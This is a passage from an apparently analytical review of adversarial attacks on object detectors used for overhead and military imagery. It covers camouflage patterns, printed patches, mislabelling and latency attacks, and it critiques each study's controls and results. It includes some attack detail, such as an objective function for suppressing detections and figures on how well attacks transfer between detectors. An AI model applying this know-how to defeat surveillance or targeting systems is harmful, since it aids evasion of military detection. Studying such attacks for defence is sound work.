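Another TNO group, van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf (2024), tested a barely visible pattern covering the entire frame in *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type*. They used recordings of nine military and civilian vehicles driving in circles, 1,000 to 4,500 metres from the camera. They trained a YOLOv3 detector to find the vehicles, then computed a pattern that shifted each pixel by at most 8 of the 255 brightness steps. An opponent would need a copy of the detector to design this pattern and, since it can't be painted on a vehicle, access to the camera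 or its video stream to apply it.

The pattern worked on vehicles it had not been designed for. The group computed it on two vehicles, a BMP-2 infantry fighting vehicle and a civilian SUV, and tested it on the other seven. In daytime infrared video, mAP fell by a median of over 95%, and average mAP dropped from 62 to 2. mAP fell by an average of 87% in infrared at night and 75% in visible light.

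Distance mattered little, since a pattern computed only at 1,500 metres still reduced mAP by an average of 89% at the seven other distances. The abstract gives a median reduction of over 95% for this test, but the median in the detailed results is about 90%.

The group used a better control than the earlier study did. They shuffled the pixels of the finished pattern, which kept its brightness values but destroyed their arrangement. The shuffled pattern reduced mAP by only 16%, and random noise reduced it by less than 1%, so most of the effect came from the arrangement of the pixels.

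The trials with weaker patterns also show how mAP can mislead. When the pattern could shift pixels by only four steps, mAP fell sharply, from 59 to 39, but the detector still found 72% of the vehicles, compared with 70% without a pattern. When the limit was eight steps, it found 4%.

The attack was much weaker when the sensor changed. The group had trained a separate YOLOv3 detector for each kind of video. A pattern computed for daytime infrared reduced mAP by 39% at night and by 29% in visible light. A pattern computed for visible light reduced it by only 7% in daytime infrared and 2% at night.

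This suggests that the CIFAR-10 test understates the value of secrecy. In that test, an attacker who knew the network design but lacked the training data did almost as much damage as one who had the model. In the TNO test, a pattern computed on a detector with the same design as the target but different training images lost more than half of its effect. The comparison is loose because the sensor also changed, but an attacker might well face both changes at once.

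Van Lier and colleagues add that hiding every object could reveal the attack. If a detector normally reports cars and people on a busy road and suddenly reports nothing, its operators may become suspicious.

### Limits on paint and shape

A vehicle's crew can't cover its windows, and a full-colour wrap requires expensive printing and skilled installers. In *Texture- and Shape-Based Adversarial Attacks for Overhead Image Vehicle Detection*, Yeghiazaryan, Namburu and colleagues (2024) studied how much such limits weaken an attack. They placed 3D models of vehicles on aerial backgrounds and computed a colour scheme to fool the detectors RetinaNet, Faster R-CNN and YOLOv5 together. They then restricted the scheme to blocks about 15 centimetres wide, to certain parts of the vehicle, or to a few colours.

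They computed the patterns and ran the first test in one program, PyTorch3D, then repeated the test with more realistic images from another, Blender. Their success rate is the share of previously detected vehicles that the detectors missed after the change, minus any that they newly found.

| Change to the vehicle | Success in PyTorch3D | Success in Blender |
|---|---|---|
| Any colours, whole vehicle | 95.8% | 70.0% |
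| Any colours in 15 cm blocks, whole vehicle | 94.8% | 63.8% |
| Any colours, windows and some other parts left clear | 75.8% | 44.4% |
| Blocks in five background colours, windows and some other parts left clear | 12.7% | 44.6% |
| Random blocks in background colours, whole vehicle | 3.2% | 20.2% |
| New shape, original colours | 89.8% | 78.9% |

Coarse blocks are easier to paint and weakened the attack only slightly. Leaving parts of the vehicle clear weakened it more. The most practical scheme, which used blocks in five background colours, was much less successful in both tests than unrestricted colours.

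Changing only the rendering program lowered the unrestricted pattern's success rate from 95.8% to 70.0%, which gives some idea of how much less effective a pattern might be in a real photograph. The practical scheme did better in Blender, but that may be partly because the detectors were worse at recognizing even ordinary vehicles there. Random blocks also became more successful. The computed arrangement therefore probably accounts for only part of the 44.6%.

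Changing the vehicle's shape worked well but required bulges of up to 40% of its width. Combining coloured blocks with bulges of up to 20% reached about 78% in Blender, but neither design would be easy to build or drive.

The attacked detectors were trained on rendered images. Their average precision on real aerial photographs was 49% to 64%, compared with 80% to 96% for detectors trained on real photographs, so the ranking of the schemes is more reliable than the exact percentages.

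### Are the patches easier to find than the vehicles?

If a patch is conspicuous, a second detector could look for the patch itself. Van Etten (2022) tested this in *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery* and questioned whether such patches count as camouflage.

Van Etten first pasted ten patches from earlier studies, including some by Adhikari and colleagues, onto satellite images. A detector trained to find these patches reached an F1 score of 0.999. F1 combines precision and recall in one number from 0 to 1, and is high only when both are high. In a blog post about this test, *The Promises and Perils of Adversarial Camouflage*, Van Etten concluded that patches this easy to find are not much of a concern, even if they confuse an aircraft detector.

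The next test used VisDrone, a collection of drone photographs taken from many heights and angles. Van Etten trained a detector to find cars, vans, trucks and buses, then computed 24 new patches to fool it, varying in size, colour and transparency. The detector's average F1 was 0.55 on unmarked vehicles and 0.38 on vehicles with patches. A separate patch detector, trained on ten of the 24, found the patches with an average F1 of 0.68. That is 24% higher than the score for unmarked vehicles, so the patches were on average easier to detect than the vehicles they were meant to hide.

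Larger and more opaque patches hid vehicles better, but the patches themselves were easier to find. Van Etten gave each patch the higher of the two detectors' scores, reasoning that a vehicle isn't hidden if either detector finds something. Only four of the 24 patches scored below 0.55, the score for unmarked vehicles. An armed force that ran both detectors might therefore find a patched vehicle more easily than an unmarked one.

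The 24% figure is open to challenge because a better vehicle detector could have reversed the comparison. The one tested scored 0.72 on cars, higher than the average for patches, but its scores of 0.43 for trucks and 0.46 for vans pulled its average down. It had to distinguish four similar kinds of vehicle, while the patch detector only had to find patches.

An attacker could also use a pattern that the patch detector has never seen. The detector missed two black-and-white patches almost entirely, with F1 scores of 0.13 and 0.12, and they still reduced the vehicle detector's score to 0.25 and 0.38. Van Etten thinks it missed them because they looked very different from the ten training patches. But the patch detector averaged about 0.73 on the other 12 patches it had not trained on, nearly the same as the 0.75 on those it had. The defender needs a varied collection of patterns but doesn't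 need a copy of every one, and Van Etten leaves open how large the collection must be.

False alarms are another problem for the defender. Van Etten tested the patch detector on images in which many vehicles carried patches. Its precision would probably be much lower in a wide-area search, where patches are rare.

Finding a patch also doesn't reveal what is under it. If an opponent put the same pattern on tanks and supply trucks, analysts who found it could tell that something was being hidden but not which vehicles were tanks.

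These replies weaken the 24% figure more than they weaken the objection. An opponent who uses a colourful patch of a familiar type still risks drawing attention to the vehicle if someone is looking for patches.

### Mislabelling

When an attack changes only the label, the box stays on the screen, so an analyst may notice the error by checking the image but may miss it if they trust the detector. Adhikari and colleagues cite an experiment by Aurdal and colleagues in which patches made a classifier label a military vessel as civilian.

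In *Adversarial Examples in Remote Sensing*, Czaja, Fendley and colleagues (2018) tried to make a classifier mislabel whole satellite scenes. The classifier sorts scenes by how the land or buildings are used, for example as a hospital or a crop field. It does not locate individual objects, so the experiment shows how an opponent might disguise a site's function, but not how a detector would label the vehicles parked there.

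The team used 66 sites with at least eight satellite images each. They had full access to the classifier and used only images that it had labelled correctly. They pasted a coloured square, 30 to 50 metres wide on the ground, in the middle of each scene. They wanted the classifier to label the scene as a crop field, hospital, office building or park. In one case, the classifier labelled a place of worship as a hospital.

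A square computed from a single image of the site produced the intended label in 11.9% to 19.2% of cases, depending on the square's size. Using four images raised the rate to between 31.3% and 53.1%. The classifier gave a wrong label of any kind more often, in up to 67.3% of cases.

The count of all wrong labels is hard to interpret because the team didn't test whether a plain 50-metre square in the middle of a scene would also confuse the classifier. A plain square would be much less likely to produce a label chosen in advance, so the lower figures for those labels are better evidence that the computed pattern worked.

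Even these figures may overstate how well the attack would work on future satellite passes. The team measured success across all the images of a site, apparently including those they had used to compute the square. At a site with eight images, the four used to compute the square would make up half of the test. Some of the improvement may therefore come from testing the square on the images it was designed for.

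The effect can be fragile. A square on a helipad made the classifier label the scene an office building, but in the next, very similar image of the same site, the classifier correctly labelled it a helipad. The team had already left out images with heavy cloud, a low sun or a steep viewing angle. The attack also tended to fail on large sites such as stadiums, where the square filled fewer pixels.

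Later attacks no longer required a copy of the target model. *Universal Adversarial Examples in Remote Sensing* (2022) describes a black-box attack that uses a surrogate model to compute adversarial examples against scene classifiers.

The evidence that patches can make detectors mislabel individual vehicles is weaker. Two of Van Etten's 24 patches attacked only the class scores, for instance to make the detector call a car a truck. The larger, more opaque one reduced the average F1 from 0.55 to 0.29, about as much as similar patches designed to hide vehicles. But F1 falls whether a vehicle is missed or mislabelled, so the result doesn't show how many vehicles were detected but given the wrong label.

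### Do the results hold for current detectors?

Many of the older experiments used early YOLO models. Tests from 2025 and 2026 show that newer detectors are still vulnerable when the attacker has a copy of the model. A pattern computed on one detector design is much less certain to work on another.

*Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space* (2026) reports attacks on detectors that combine visible and infrared drone images. With full access to the detector, the attack succeeded 89% of the time against one based on YOLOv8 and 64% of the time against another, COMO. Patches computed on one detector and tested on another succeeded in 59% to 91% of cases. Success against COMO stayed stable across confidence thresholds from 0.3 to 0.7, so lowering the threshold would not have recovered most of the hidden vehicles.

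Evasion attacks can also work on transformers, the type of network used in many newer detectors. Transformers use a mechanism called attention to relate distant parts of an image, while most older detectors are convolutional networks, which build up their analysis from small neighbourhoods of pixels. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) describes a black-box attack that relies on querying the model, which an opponent could rarely do with a military detector. The patches suppressed detection in 77.5% of cases on YOLOv5 and 89.7% on Faster R-CNN, both convolutional, and in 59.1% on YOLOS, a transformer.

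Attacks transfer unevenly between convolutional detectors and transformers. *AdvSerial* (2026), a study of pedestrian detectors, found that a patch computed on YOLOv5 worked 87% of the time on the older YOLOv2. Patches computed on YOLO models worked only 4% to 30% of the time on Faster R-CNN, and 16% to 62% on a transformer. Patches computed on the transformer worked about 74% of the time on YOLO models. *Corrupting Attention* (2026) also reports that attacks designed for convolutional detectors transfer poorly to transformers, and presents a new attack on the attention mechanism.

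Other results are more favourable to the attacker. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) claims strong transfer between YOLO models and Faster R-CNN in both directions, though the attack generally worked better on one of the two image collections. The conflict with *AdvSerial* may come from differences in the patches, images or detector training.

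A shared backbone may explain some of the variation. The backbone is the part of a detector that extracts features from the image before other parts draw the boxes. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) found that attacks transferred between models with the same type of backbone, even when one model detected objects and the other traced their outlines. An opponent who guessed the backbone correctly might therefore not need to know the rest of the detector's design.

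Some recent evidence lacks a necessary control. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) tested patches designed for image classifiers. On Faster R-CNN, the patches alone reduced mAP only from 36.9 to 33.6, while patches combined with image noise reduced it to 20.9. The combination also reduced mAP from 36.7 to 15.9 on YOLOv8 and from 45.7 to 25.5 on YOLOv11. Without results for noise alone, these figures don't show how much the patches contributed to the combined drops. *Vision Transformers* (2025) found that patches computed on a convolutional detector fooled transformer classifiers, but left the comparison with random noise to future work.

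The evidence is less direct for vision-language models, which take both images and text as input. In *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025) attacked two such models, LLaVA-1.5 and Llama 3.2 Vision, and found that both became less accurate at answering questions about pictures. Llama was less accurate than LLaVA on unaltered images but lost less accuracy under attack, so a model's ordinary test scores may be a poor guide to its resistance. The study did not test them on drawing boxes around objects, and both models are now old, so it remains uncertain how often a pattern would hide a tank from a newer model asked to find one in an aerial image.

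## Experiments that make detectors report objects that are not there

An attacker can add false targets to a detector's output in several ways. A printed patch can pass for a target, so that the detector reports a tank where there is only a sheet of cloth. A change to the whole image can stop the software from removing duplicate boxes, so that one tank appears as dozens. A similar change can fill the image with phantom boxes while leaving the boxes on real objects in place. Attackers usually do this to slow the system down. Nguyen and colleagues call both redundant boxes and non-existent objects "object fabrication", but the two cause different problems for an analyst.

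### Patches that pass for a target

Brown and colleagues fooled classifiers with their toaster sticker and expected such a sticker to make a detector report a toaster where it lay. *APRICOT* (2020) tested this kind of attack on detectors with a collection of more than 1,000 photographs of printed patches in public places, taken from different distances and angles and in different light. Each patch was designed to make one of three detectors report a chosen everyday object. Some patches made the targeted detector report that object, and sometimes other detectors too, but the effect was hard to maintain in uncontrolled conditions.

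These were photographs of everyday places, so they are weak evidence about a sheet seen from hundreds of metres up. An overhead test would also need a control sheet printed with an ordinary photograph of a tank from above. This control matters more for overhead images than for street scenes. At 30 centimetres per pixel, a tank 7 metres long and 3.5 metres wide covers about 23 by 12 pixels. A printed photograph could reproduce most of the detail that a sensor records at that size, and the attacker would need no knowledge of the detector. Brown and colleagues found that their computed sticker worked much better than a picture of a toaster, but the result may differ when the target covers only a few hundred pixels.

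### Shrinking boxes to keep duplicates

The YOLOv3 detector proposes 10,647 candidate boxes per image, and a confidence threshold and non-maximum suppression normally remove nearly all of them. In *Daedalus*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2019) computed changes to images that get boxes past both steps. The changes raise the boxes' confidence above the threshold and shrink the boxes so that they no longer overlap.

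Two boxes, each 20 pixels square, with centres 5 pixels apart, have an IoU of 0.6, so suppression with a limit of 0.45 deletes the lower-scoring one. If both shrink to 6 pixels square around the same centres, their IoU falls to 0.09 and suppression keeps both.

For the class under attack, the computer minimises the average of this quantity over the boxes:

(p · s − 1)² + (w · h / (W · H))²

Here p is a box's objectness and s its highest class score, w and h are the box's width and height, and W and H are those of the image. The first part pushes the confidence towards 1 and the second pushes the box's area towards 0. The team also tried directly minimising the overlap between every pair of boxes, which took about 40 minutes per image instead of 22. At medium strength, this succeeded on 40% of ten test images, compared with 100% for the simpler method.

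The number of boxes in 100 everyday photographs rose from 812 to 286,469. The share of reported boxes that were false, which Wang and colleagues call the false positive rate, reached 99.9% in the strongest attacks. The detector's mAP fell from between 45 and 59 on unaltered images to 0 in all but the weakest attacks.

The 99.9% figure includes tiny boxes on real objects, which count as false because they overlap the true box too little. It doesn't separate them from boxes on empty background.

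An attacker can also restrict the attack to one class, such as cars. The team tried to counter the attack by discarding boxes below a minimum size, but this barely helped. The same rule would be riskier in aerial imagery, where it could discard real vehicles that are only a few pixels across.

These attacks require a copy of the detector. Of 1,696 detection projects counted on the code-sharing site GitHub, 92% used one of seven models, and many loaded the same pretrained weights. The team therefore computed one altered image against three popular detectors, YOLOv3, SSD and RetinaNet, and it defeated suppression in all three. This is weak evidence that the attack transfers to other detectors, because the image was computed using all three models. The team concedes that attacking a completely unknown detector remains difficult.

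They also printed the pattern on posters and tested them indoors. The largest worked at distances of 0.2 to 1.8 metres and at up to 19.5 degrees to either side, while the smallest stopped working beyond 1.2 metres. The largest poster would have to be 100 times as wide to fill as much of the picture from 180 metres as it did from 1.8 metres through the same lens. A zoom lens would reduce the required size, but haze, the steeper viewing angle and the drone's movement would still make the attack harder.

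### Phantom boxes that cause delay

Suppression takes longer when it receives more boxes, because the software compares each box it keeps with every remaining box. If no two boxes overlap enough for one to be deleted, n boxes require n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, which is 4,950 for 100 boxes and about 184 million for 19,200.

Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues (2022), in *Phantom Sponges*, exploited this to slow detectors down. They used 1,500 street scenes to compute a single pattern to add to every image, and tested it on 500 others. They optimized the pattern to produce more boxes above the threshold and to make boxes smaller. They also optimized it to preserve the original detections, so that the attack would go unnoticed for longer.

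The pattern increased processing time by 45%, while the detector still found 77% of the objects it had found before. In a separate video test, processing time rose much more, from 25 to about 62 milliseconds per frame (from about 40 frames per second to about 16), so the 45% figure doesn't apply to every condition. Random colour noise caused no delay and shortened the suppression step.

As the attack added more phantoms, the detector kept fewer real detections. When Shapira and colleagues put all the weight on creating boxes, 19,200 candidates reached suppression, but only 18% of the original objects remained. When they put some weight on preserving the original objects, the pattern added 13,800 candidates and 56% of the objects remained. This pattern placed the phantoms mostly at the sides of the picture, because objects in driving scenes tend to appear in the middle. Aerial images lack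 this regular layout, so adding phantoms without disturbing real detections would probably be harder.

The survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports the same limitation in a newer attack called Groundswell. Groundswell's most aggressive version raised the number of candidates from 101 to about 19,000 and the processing time from 15.2 to 41.4 milliseconds, but the detector kept only 18% of its original detections. With a gentler version, the detector kept 64% and took 24.0 milliseconds.

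*Overload* (2023) reports a much larger delay on the Jetson NX, a small computer built to run models inside devices. The attack created over 20,000 false objects in more than 90% of images and made processing take about 13 times as long. That reduced the computer's capacity from about 61 images per second, at 16.4 milliseconds each, to fewer than five.

All these attacks alter the image digitally. Muller, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating physical latency attacks against camera-based perception*, instead projected light patterns into the scene. According to the survey, this increased the number of detected objects by an average of 506%, to about six times the original number, and caused delays of up to 8.1 seconds. They designed the attack for autonomous vehicle cameras. Using it against a satellite would require lighting a large area of ground brightly enough to show up in daylight.

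Other attacks have created false objects without knowledge of the target detector. *Steal Now and Attack Later* (2024) prepared them using models the attacker could run privately. It succeeded against several common detectors and Google's commercial image-recognition service, for under a dollar per image, according to the survey. The attacker still had to supply the altered image, which is easy with a public service but hard with a military image archive.

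### A check on practicality

Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2025), in *Latency NMS Attacks*, argue that attacks on suppression have little effect under realistic conditions. They built a test framework, EVADE, and applied it to Daedalus, Overload, Phantom Sponges and a successor, Beyond PhantomSponges. Their tests covered 15 YOLO models, seven hardware platforms and three image collections.

The attacks did not transfer between YOLO versions, or even between sizes of the same version. The fixed patterns of Phantom Sponges and its successor also failed when the team switched to a different image collection, even from one set of driving scenes to another. An opponent would therefore need to know the exact model and have images much like those it processes. Converting a model to another file format gave no protection, but each of three defences removed the attacks' effect on the number of reported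 objects.

The conclusion about delay is less direct because the EVADE team did not time every attack on every platform. Gu and colleagues explain in their survey that the team measured how long suppression takes for different numbers of artificial boxes, then compared the times with what various applications can tolerate. The team concluded that no attack could supply enough boxes to exceed a limit of 100 to 500 milliseconds if suppression ran on a graphics processor. On an ordinary processor, an attack on YOLOv5 could cause a delay of 2 seconds, because that model can pass about 25,000 boxes to suppression. YOLOv8 can pass only about 8,000, which keeps the delay under 500 milliseconds.

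*Can't Slow me Down* (2024) seems to contradict this, finding that models converted for faster processing still took 1.1 to 13.5 times as long under the Overload attack. The disagreement is partly about what counts as a serious delay. Thirteen times 16.4 milliseconds is about 0.2 seconds, which many applications can tolerate. That would not matter to an analyst waiting for a satellite image, but it would prevent a computer on a drone from processing every frame of live video. A large video service would also need more computing power if the attack affected many of its streams.

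EVADE also shows that the number of objects reported under attack depends heavily on the output limit. The YOLO software reports at most 300 objects per image by default, but the original tests of the four attacks raised the limit to 30,000. At the default limit, the software still reported 152 to 300 objects in attacked images, compared with 6 in unaltered images. A limit of 10 reduced the number in attacked images to between 6 and 8.

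Such a low limit would be useless over a tank park, since a detector allowed 10 reports would miss at least 90 of 100 tanks. Even the default limit could cause false negatives during an attack. The software keeps the boxes with the highest scores, so 300 false boxes that outscore the real tanks would fill the list and leave the analyst with no report of the tanks.

### Detectors without suppression

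Several newer detectors, including YOLOv10, YOLO26 and RT-DETR, are trained to report each object once and don't use non-maximum suppression. An attacker therefore gains nothing by shrinking boxes to evade that step. These detectors also evaluate a fixed number of candidates (300 for RT-DETR), so phantom objects can't slow them down, although the detectors can still report them.

*TrackFlood* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the survey's first author, tested all three detectors on driving video, with full access to the models. In one example, a change too faint to see raised the number of reported objects from 7 to 40. The detectors' processing time stayed within 1% of normal, but the extra objects slowed the tracker, the software that links detections from frame to frame so that each vehicle keeps one identity.

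Phantom boxes create more work for the tracker when they are far apart. The tracker merges four boxes that almost overlap completely into one track, but creates four tracks if they are spread across the picture. Gu and colleagues therefore rewarded distance between boxes when they computed the pattern.

A fixed pattern for all frames, limited to 8 brightness steps per pixel, had a modest effect. With a common tracker called ByteTrack, detection and tracking together took 1.09 to 1.47 times as long, and every frame met the 33-millisecond deadline for live video. With a limit of 32 steps, the worst slowdown was 13.54 times, with another tracker, and every frame missed the deadline. YOLOv10 then reported about 238 objects per frame.

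In a small check on six frames, the computed pattern raised the average number of detected objects per frame from 7.5 to 10.5 at 8 steps, while random noise left it between 7.3 and 7.7. Three extra objects per frame would hardly slow a computer, but if they looked plausible and stayed in place, they could mislead an analyst more than hundreds of boxes that are obviously a fault.

Keeping a false object in a tracker's output is difficult because trackers filter out many brief errors. The survey cites work suggesting that an attack may have to succeed in over 98% of detections to change the tracker's output. But false tracks can accumulate once they start. The SlowTrack attack, which works on detectors that use suppression, raised the average number of tracks held in memory from about 20 to 1,678.

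### Duplicate boxes and separate false objects

A cluster of boxes on one truck inflates the count, but software can often correct the count. At 30 centimetres per pixel, a 7-metre truck is about 23 pixels long, and 60 small boxes within that length almost certainly belong to one vehicle. A program could merge all boxes whose centres lie within 7 metres of each other. In a crowded vehicle park, however, trucks 2.5 metres wide and parked a metre apart have centres 3.5 metres apart, so the program would merge separate trucks and report too few.

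Such a rule can't filter out 60 false trucks scattered across a district, because real trucks are scattered too. Someone has to check each report or send another sensor, which uses analyst hours and satellite passes. Daedalus probably produces a mixture of duplicates and separate false objects, since YOLOv3's candidate boxes cover the whole picture. Phantom Sponges and TrackFlood mainly add false objects away from the real ones.

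None of the three demonstrated either kind of false positive in overhead imagery. Wang and colleagues used everyday photographs, Shapira and colleagues used mostly street scenes, and the TrackFlood team used driving video. The survey's comparison of attacks on perception systems lists none on aerial or satellite images. Czaja and colleagues did attack satellite scenes, but their classifier drew no boxes around objects. The claim that an opponent could use computed patterns to scatter false tanks across a satellite image is therefore an extrapolation.

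A printed sheet also has to offer some advantage over the ordinary decoys that armies already use in war. It is probably cheaper to make and move than a full-size dummy tank, but it has no height and casts no tank-shaped shadow, so an analyst who zooms in may reject it at once. The table compares the two using invented figures in arbitrary units of cost.

| | Printed sheet | Physical decoy |
|---|---|---|
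| Cost of each item | 5 | 100 |
| Chance that the detector reports it | 30% | 80% |
| Chance that an analyst accepts the report | 2% | 50% |
| Cost per report | 17 | 125 |
| Cost per accepted report | 833 | 250 |

On these figures, sheets cost less than decoys for occupying analysts but more for deceiving them. Designing the pattern would add to the cost of the sheets. If the design cost 1,000 units, spread over 100 sheets, each sheet would cost 15 units and each report 50, still less than half the cost per report of a decoy. But the 30% chance is based on the attacker knowing the detector well. If the armed force switched to another model and the chance fell to 3%, each report would cost 500 units, while a decoy that looks like a tank would probably keep most of its effect.

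## Trials with printed patterns photographed from the air

The two best-documented trials of printed patterns photographed from the air reached opposite conclusions, although both teams had full knowledge of the detectors they attacked. In Adelaide, researchers used patterns to lower a detector's scores for real cars photographed from 40 and 60 metres up. In California, a RAND team found that its patterns had almost no effect on the detection of a Jeep.

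### Cars filmed from 40 and 60 metres

Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, tried to hide cars from a YOLOv3 detector that they had retrained on overhead photographs of cars. The detector's mean average precision (mAP) on unaltered test images was 50. They filmed a side street from the tenth floor of a building, 40 metres up, and a car park from a drone at 60 metres.

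The team also knew the places and took several hundred photographs of each one in advance. The computer then adjusted a pattern to lower the highest objectness score in each photograph. It varied the pattern's size, angle, brightness and contrast at random, to allow for errors in printing and placement. The main pattern was a paper sheet of 1.19 by 0.84 metres on the car's roof. A second design was three strips on the ground around the car, each 3.2 metres long and 20 centimetres wide.

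In the team's example frames, roof sheets lowered the scores of two cars in the car park from above 0.9 to 0.32 and 0.40. The strips lowered the score of a car in the side street from 0.91 to 0.29. The detector would miss all three cars at a threshold of 0.5 but would still report them at 0.25.

The averages over whole videos vary more. The table compares them with the team's digital tests, which included a random pattern of the same size.

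| Place and pattern | Fall in average score outdoors | Digital test, computed pattern | Digital test, random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side street, roof sheet | 66% to 80% | 71% | 29% |
| Side street, strips | 25% and 57% | 81% | 22% |
| Car park, roof sheet | 25%, 49% and 79% | 88% | 51% |

Du and colleagues tested a random pattern only digitally, not on a real car, so that digital test is the best comparison available. On the side street, the roof sheet lowered scores far more than the random pattern had, whether the car was moving or parked, in sun or in shade. The results were weaker in the car park, where two of the three cars lost no more of their score than the random pattern had removed in the digital test. The third car, a blue one in the shade, had a visibly lower score than the others even without the sheet.

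A car's normal score of 0.9 would fall to about 0.18 with the best of these results and to 0.67 with the worst. The white car in the car park had nearly the worst result, so its average score would have stayed above a threshold of 0.5.

The videos with patterns in place show three cars for just under four minutes in total. They contain 5,783 frames, but consecutive frames are nearly identical, so the trial is closer to eleven tests than to thousands, with one test for each combination of car, pattern and conditions.

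The team filmed in sun and shade but studied bad weather only in digital simulations. Patterns designed with simulated rain, snow and fog lowered the detector's scores less than patterns designed without them, even on test images with simulated weather.

### A later paper with the same outdoor results

The outdoor results in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) are not an independent replication of the Adelaide trial. Woo and Lee describe the filming as part of their own evaluation, but they cite Du and colleagues in the caption to these results. All eleven values are the same as in the Adelaide trial, as are the heights, the colours of the cars and the total numbers of frames.

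The pair ran new digital tests on the side-street images and got results close to the originals. The computed roof pattern lowered the average objectness score by 73%, and a random pattern lowered it by 29%. They also report mean average precision (mAP) for each pattern. Du and colleagues had compared the patterns by average precision in a supplement, and found that computed patterns lowered it more than random ones.

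| Pattern | mAP, computed | mAP, random | Share of the loss that the random pattern also caused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.2 | 56.2 | – |
| Roof sheet | 6.0 | 20.0 | 72% |
| Three strips around the car | 7.5 | 27.3 | 59% |
| Two strips beside the car | 10.9 | 39.7 | 37% |

The computed roof pattern lowered mAP by 50 points, and the random one lowered it by 36. Most of the loss therefore came from covering the roof with something unfamiliar, which an attacker could do without a copy of the detector. Computing the pattern added the other 14 points. Woo and Lee conclude that the computed patterns were the main cause of the loss, but their test of the random pattern contradicts this for the roof sheet, at least when mAP is the measure.

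The random pattern looks less important when measured by objectness score, where it caused about 40% of the fall. The two measures probably differ because a car can go undetected without losing its whole score. A 29% drop is enough to take a car from 0.65 to below 0.5. A random sheet might therefore have hidden some of the real cars in Adelaide too.

Whether simulating weather helps also depends on the measure. The roof pattern designed with simulated weather lowered the average score less than the one designed without it, but cut mAP further, to 4.1 compared with 6.0. Woo and Lee rank the patterns by score and conclude that simulating weather doesn't help. Ranking them by mAP would slightly favour simulating it. Du and colleagues, however, found that simulating weather made the patterns less effective by average precision as well.

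### A Jeep in the desert

*Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives the technical details of what appears to be the same Jeep trial that Zhang and colleagues summarise in their RAND report. A drone followed a Jeep Wrangler around a property in the Mojave desert, mostly at 400 feet (122 metres) but sometimes much lower. The team fixed printed patterns to the Jeep and laid others on the ground along its route. The main patterns were printed on sheets of matte paper 4 feet (1.2 metres) square.

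They attacked versions of Faster R-CNN retrained on three collections of images, one each from satellites, aircraft and a low-flying drone. None came from the test site. The near-zero detection rates Zhang and colleagues report for digital patches are mean average precision (mAP) scores. Hartnett and colleagues also give average recall, and the two measures diverge. The table shows their results for the larger of two digital patches.

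| Detector's training images | Measure | No patch | Random patch | Computed patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite | mAP | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Satellite | Average recall | 12 | 7 | 3 |
| Aircraft | mAP | 45 | 27 | 0 |
| Aircraft | Average recall | 62 | 38 | 1 |
| Drone (a Humvee) | mAP | 71 | 71 | 2 |
| Drone (a Humvee) | Average recall | 77 | 76 | 73 |

The patch almost eliminated the drone detector's mAP, yet the detector still found nearly as many Humvees as before. The main effect was many false detections on and around the patch. The recall figure includes boxes with low scores, so an operator using a high threshold might have missed more of the vehicles. Even so, calling the result a near-total failure to detect is misleading. The satellite figures mean little, because that detector hardly worked before the attack. The organisers of the competition for which the images were collected had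 released a baseline model that scored about 22.

Hartnett and colleagues found no outdoor frame in which a printed patch worked as intended. The team had expected the patch to create false detections on itself and suppress the detections around it. Zhang and colleagues describe a partial effect at about 100 feet, where the detectors drew two boxes on the Jeep instead of one. The two accounts conflict unless Hartnett and colleagues did not count a split box as a success. In either case, an analyst would still have seen a box on the Jeep.

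The team then checked their procedure for mistakes. When they photographed the sheets close up with a phone, the detector made many false reports on them, so printing had not ruined the patterns. Patches pasted digitally into the desert footage also worked. But when the team used a phone to photograph the Jeep with several sheets attached, the detector made no false reports on the patches, which led them to suspect scale and lighting.

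A further digital test supported scale as the cause. In one example, shrinking either the patch or the background image to 89.5% of its size removed the effect. The scale mismatch was far greater outdoors. The smaller satellite pattern was 160 pixels wide, or 48 metres on the ground at 30 centimetres per pixel, which is about ten car lengths. The team printed it on a sheet that fitted on one car's roof, about one-fortieth of that width. The drone's finer pixels partly made up for this in the image, but the pattern was still far too small relative to the vehicles.

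The same numbers may explain the RAND report's claim that an attacker would plausibly need patches at least as large as a football field. The digital satellite patterns represented squares 48 and 96 metres wide. Hartnett and colleagues say they did not explore other patch sizes, so the trial doesn't show how small a working pattern could be. In digital tests by Adhikari and colleagues, patches covering only 4% of the box around an aircraft were highly effective.

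### Why the two teams disagree

Du and colleagues call printed patterns a realistic threat and extend the warning to detectors that process satellite images. Hartnett and colleagues conclude that such patterns are not a major security threat to overhead detection. Several differences between the trials could explain the disagreement.

| | Du and colleagues | Hartnett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
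| Height | 40 and 60 metres | Up to 122 metres |
| Detector | YOLOv3 | Faster R-CNN |
| What the designers knew | The model, the place and the camera's height | The model and its training images |
| What the computer optimised | A lower objectness score | A higher overall detection error |
| Scale of the pattern | Matched to the printed size | Up to 40 times larger than the printed size |
| Random pattern outdoors | Not tested | Not tested |
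| Outcome | Average scores fell by 25% to 80% | No frame in which a patch worked as intended |

Height can't be the whole explanation, because the RAND patches also failed in frames taken at close range. The patterns' design goals probably mattered more. The Adelaide patterns were designed to hide cars, while the RAND patterns were designed to make the detector as wrong as possible, which they did largely by causing false detections on the patches themselves. Hartnett and colleagues point out that such a patch, fixed to a vehicle, would replace one detection with another. Their trial was therefore a poor test of whether a pattern can hide the vehicle that carries it.

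Du and colleagues also favoured the attacker by computing each pattern from photographs taken at the same place and height as the final test. The RAND trial is more realistic in this respect, because an opponent would rarely know which drone will pass overhead or how high it will fly. But a capable opponent would at least try to allow for changes in scale and angle. RAND's designers did so for only one pattern, which they prepared for sizes from half to double the original. That pattern worked no better than the others, perhaps because the real change in scale was much larger.

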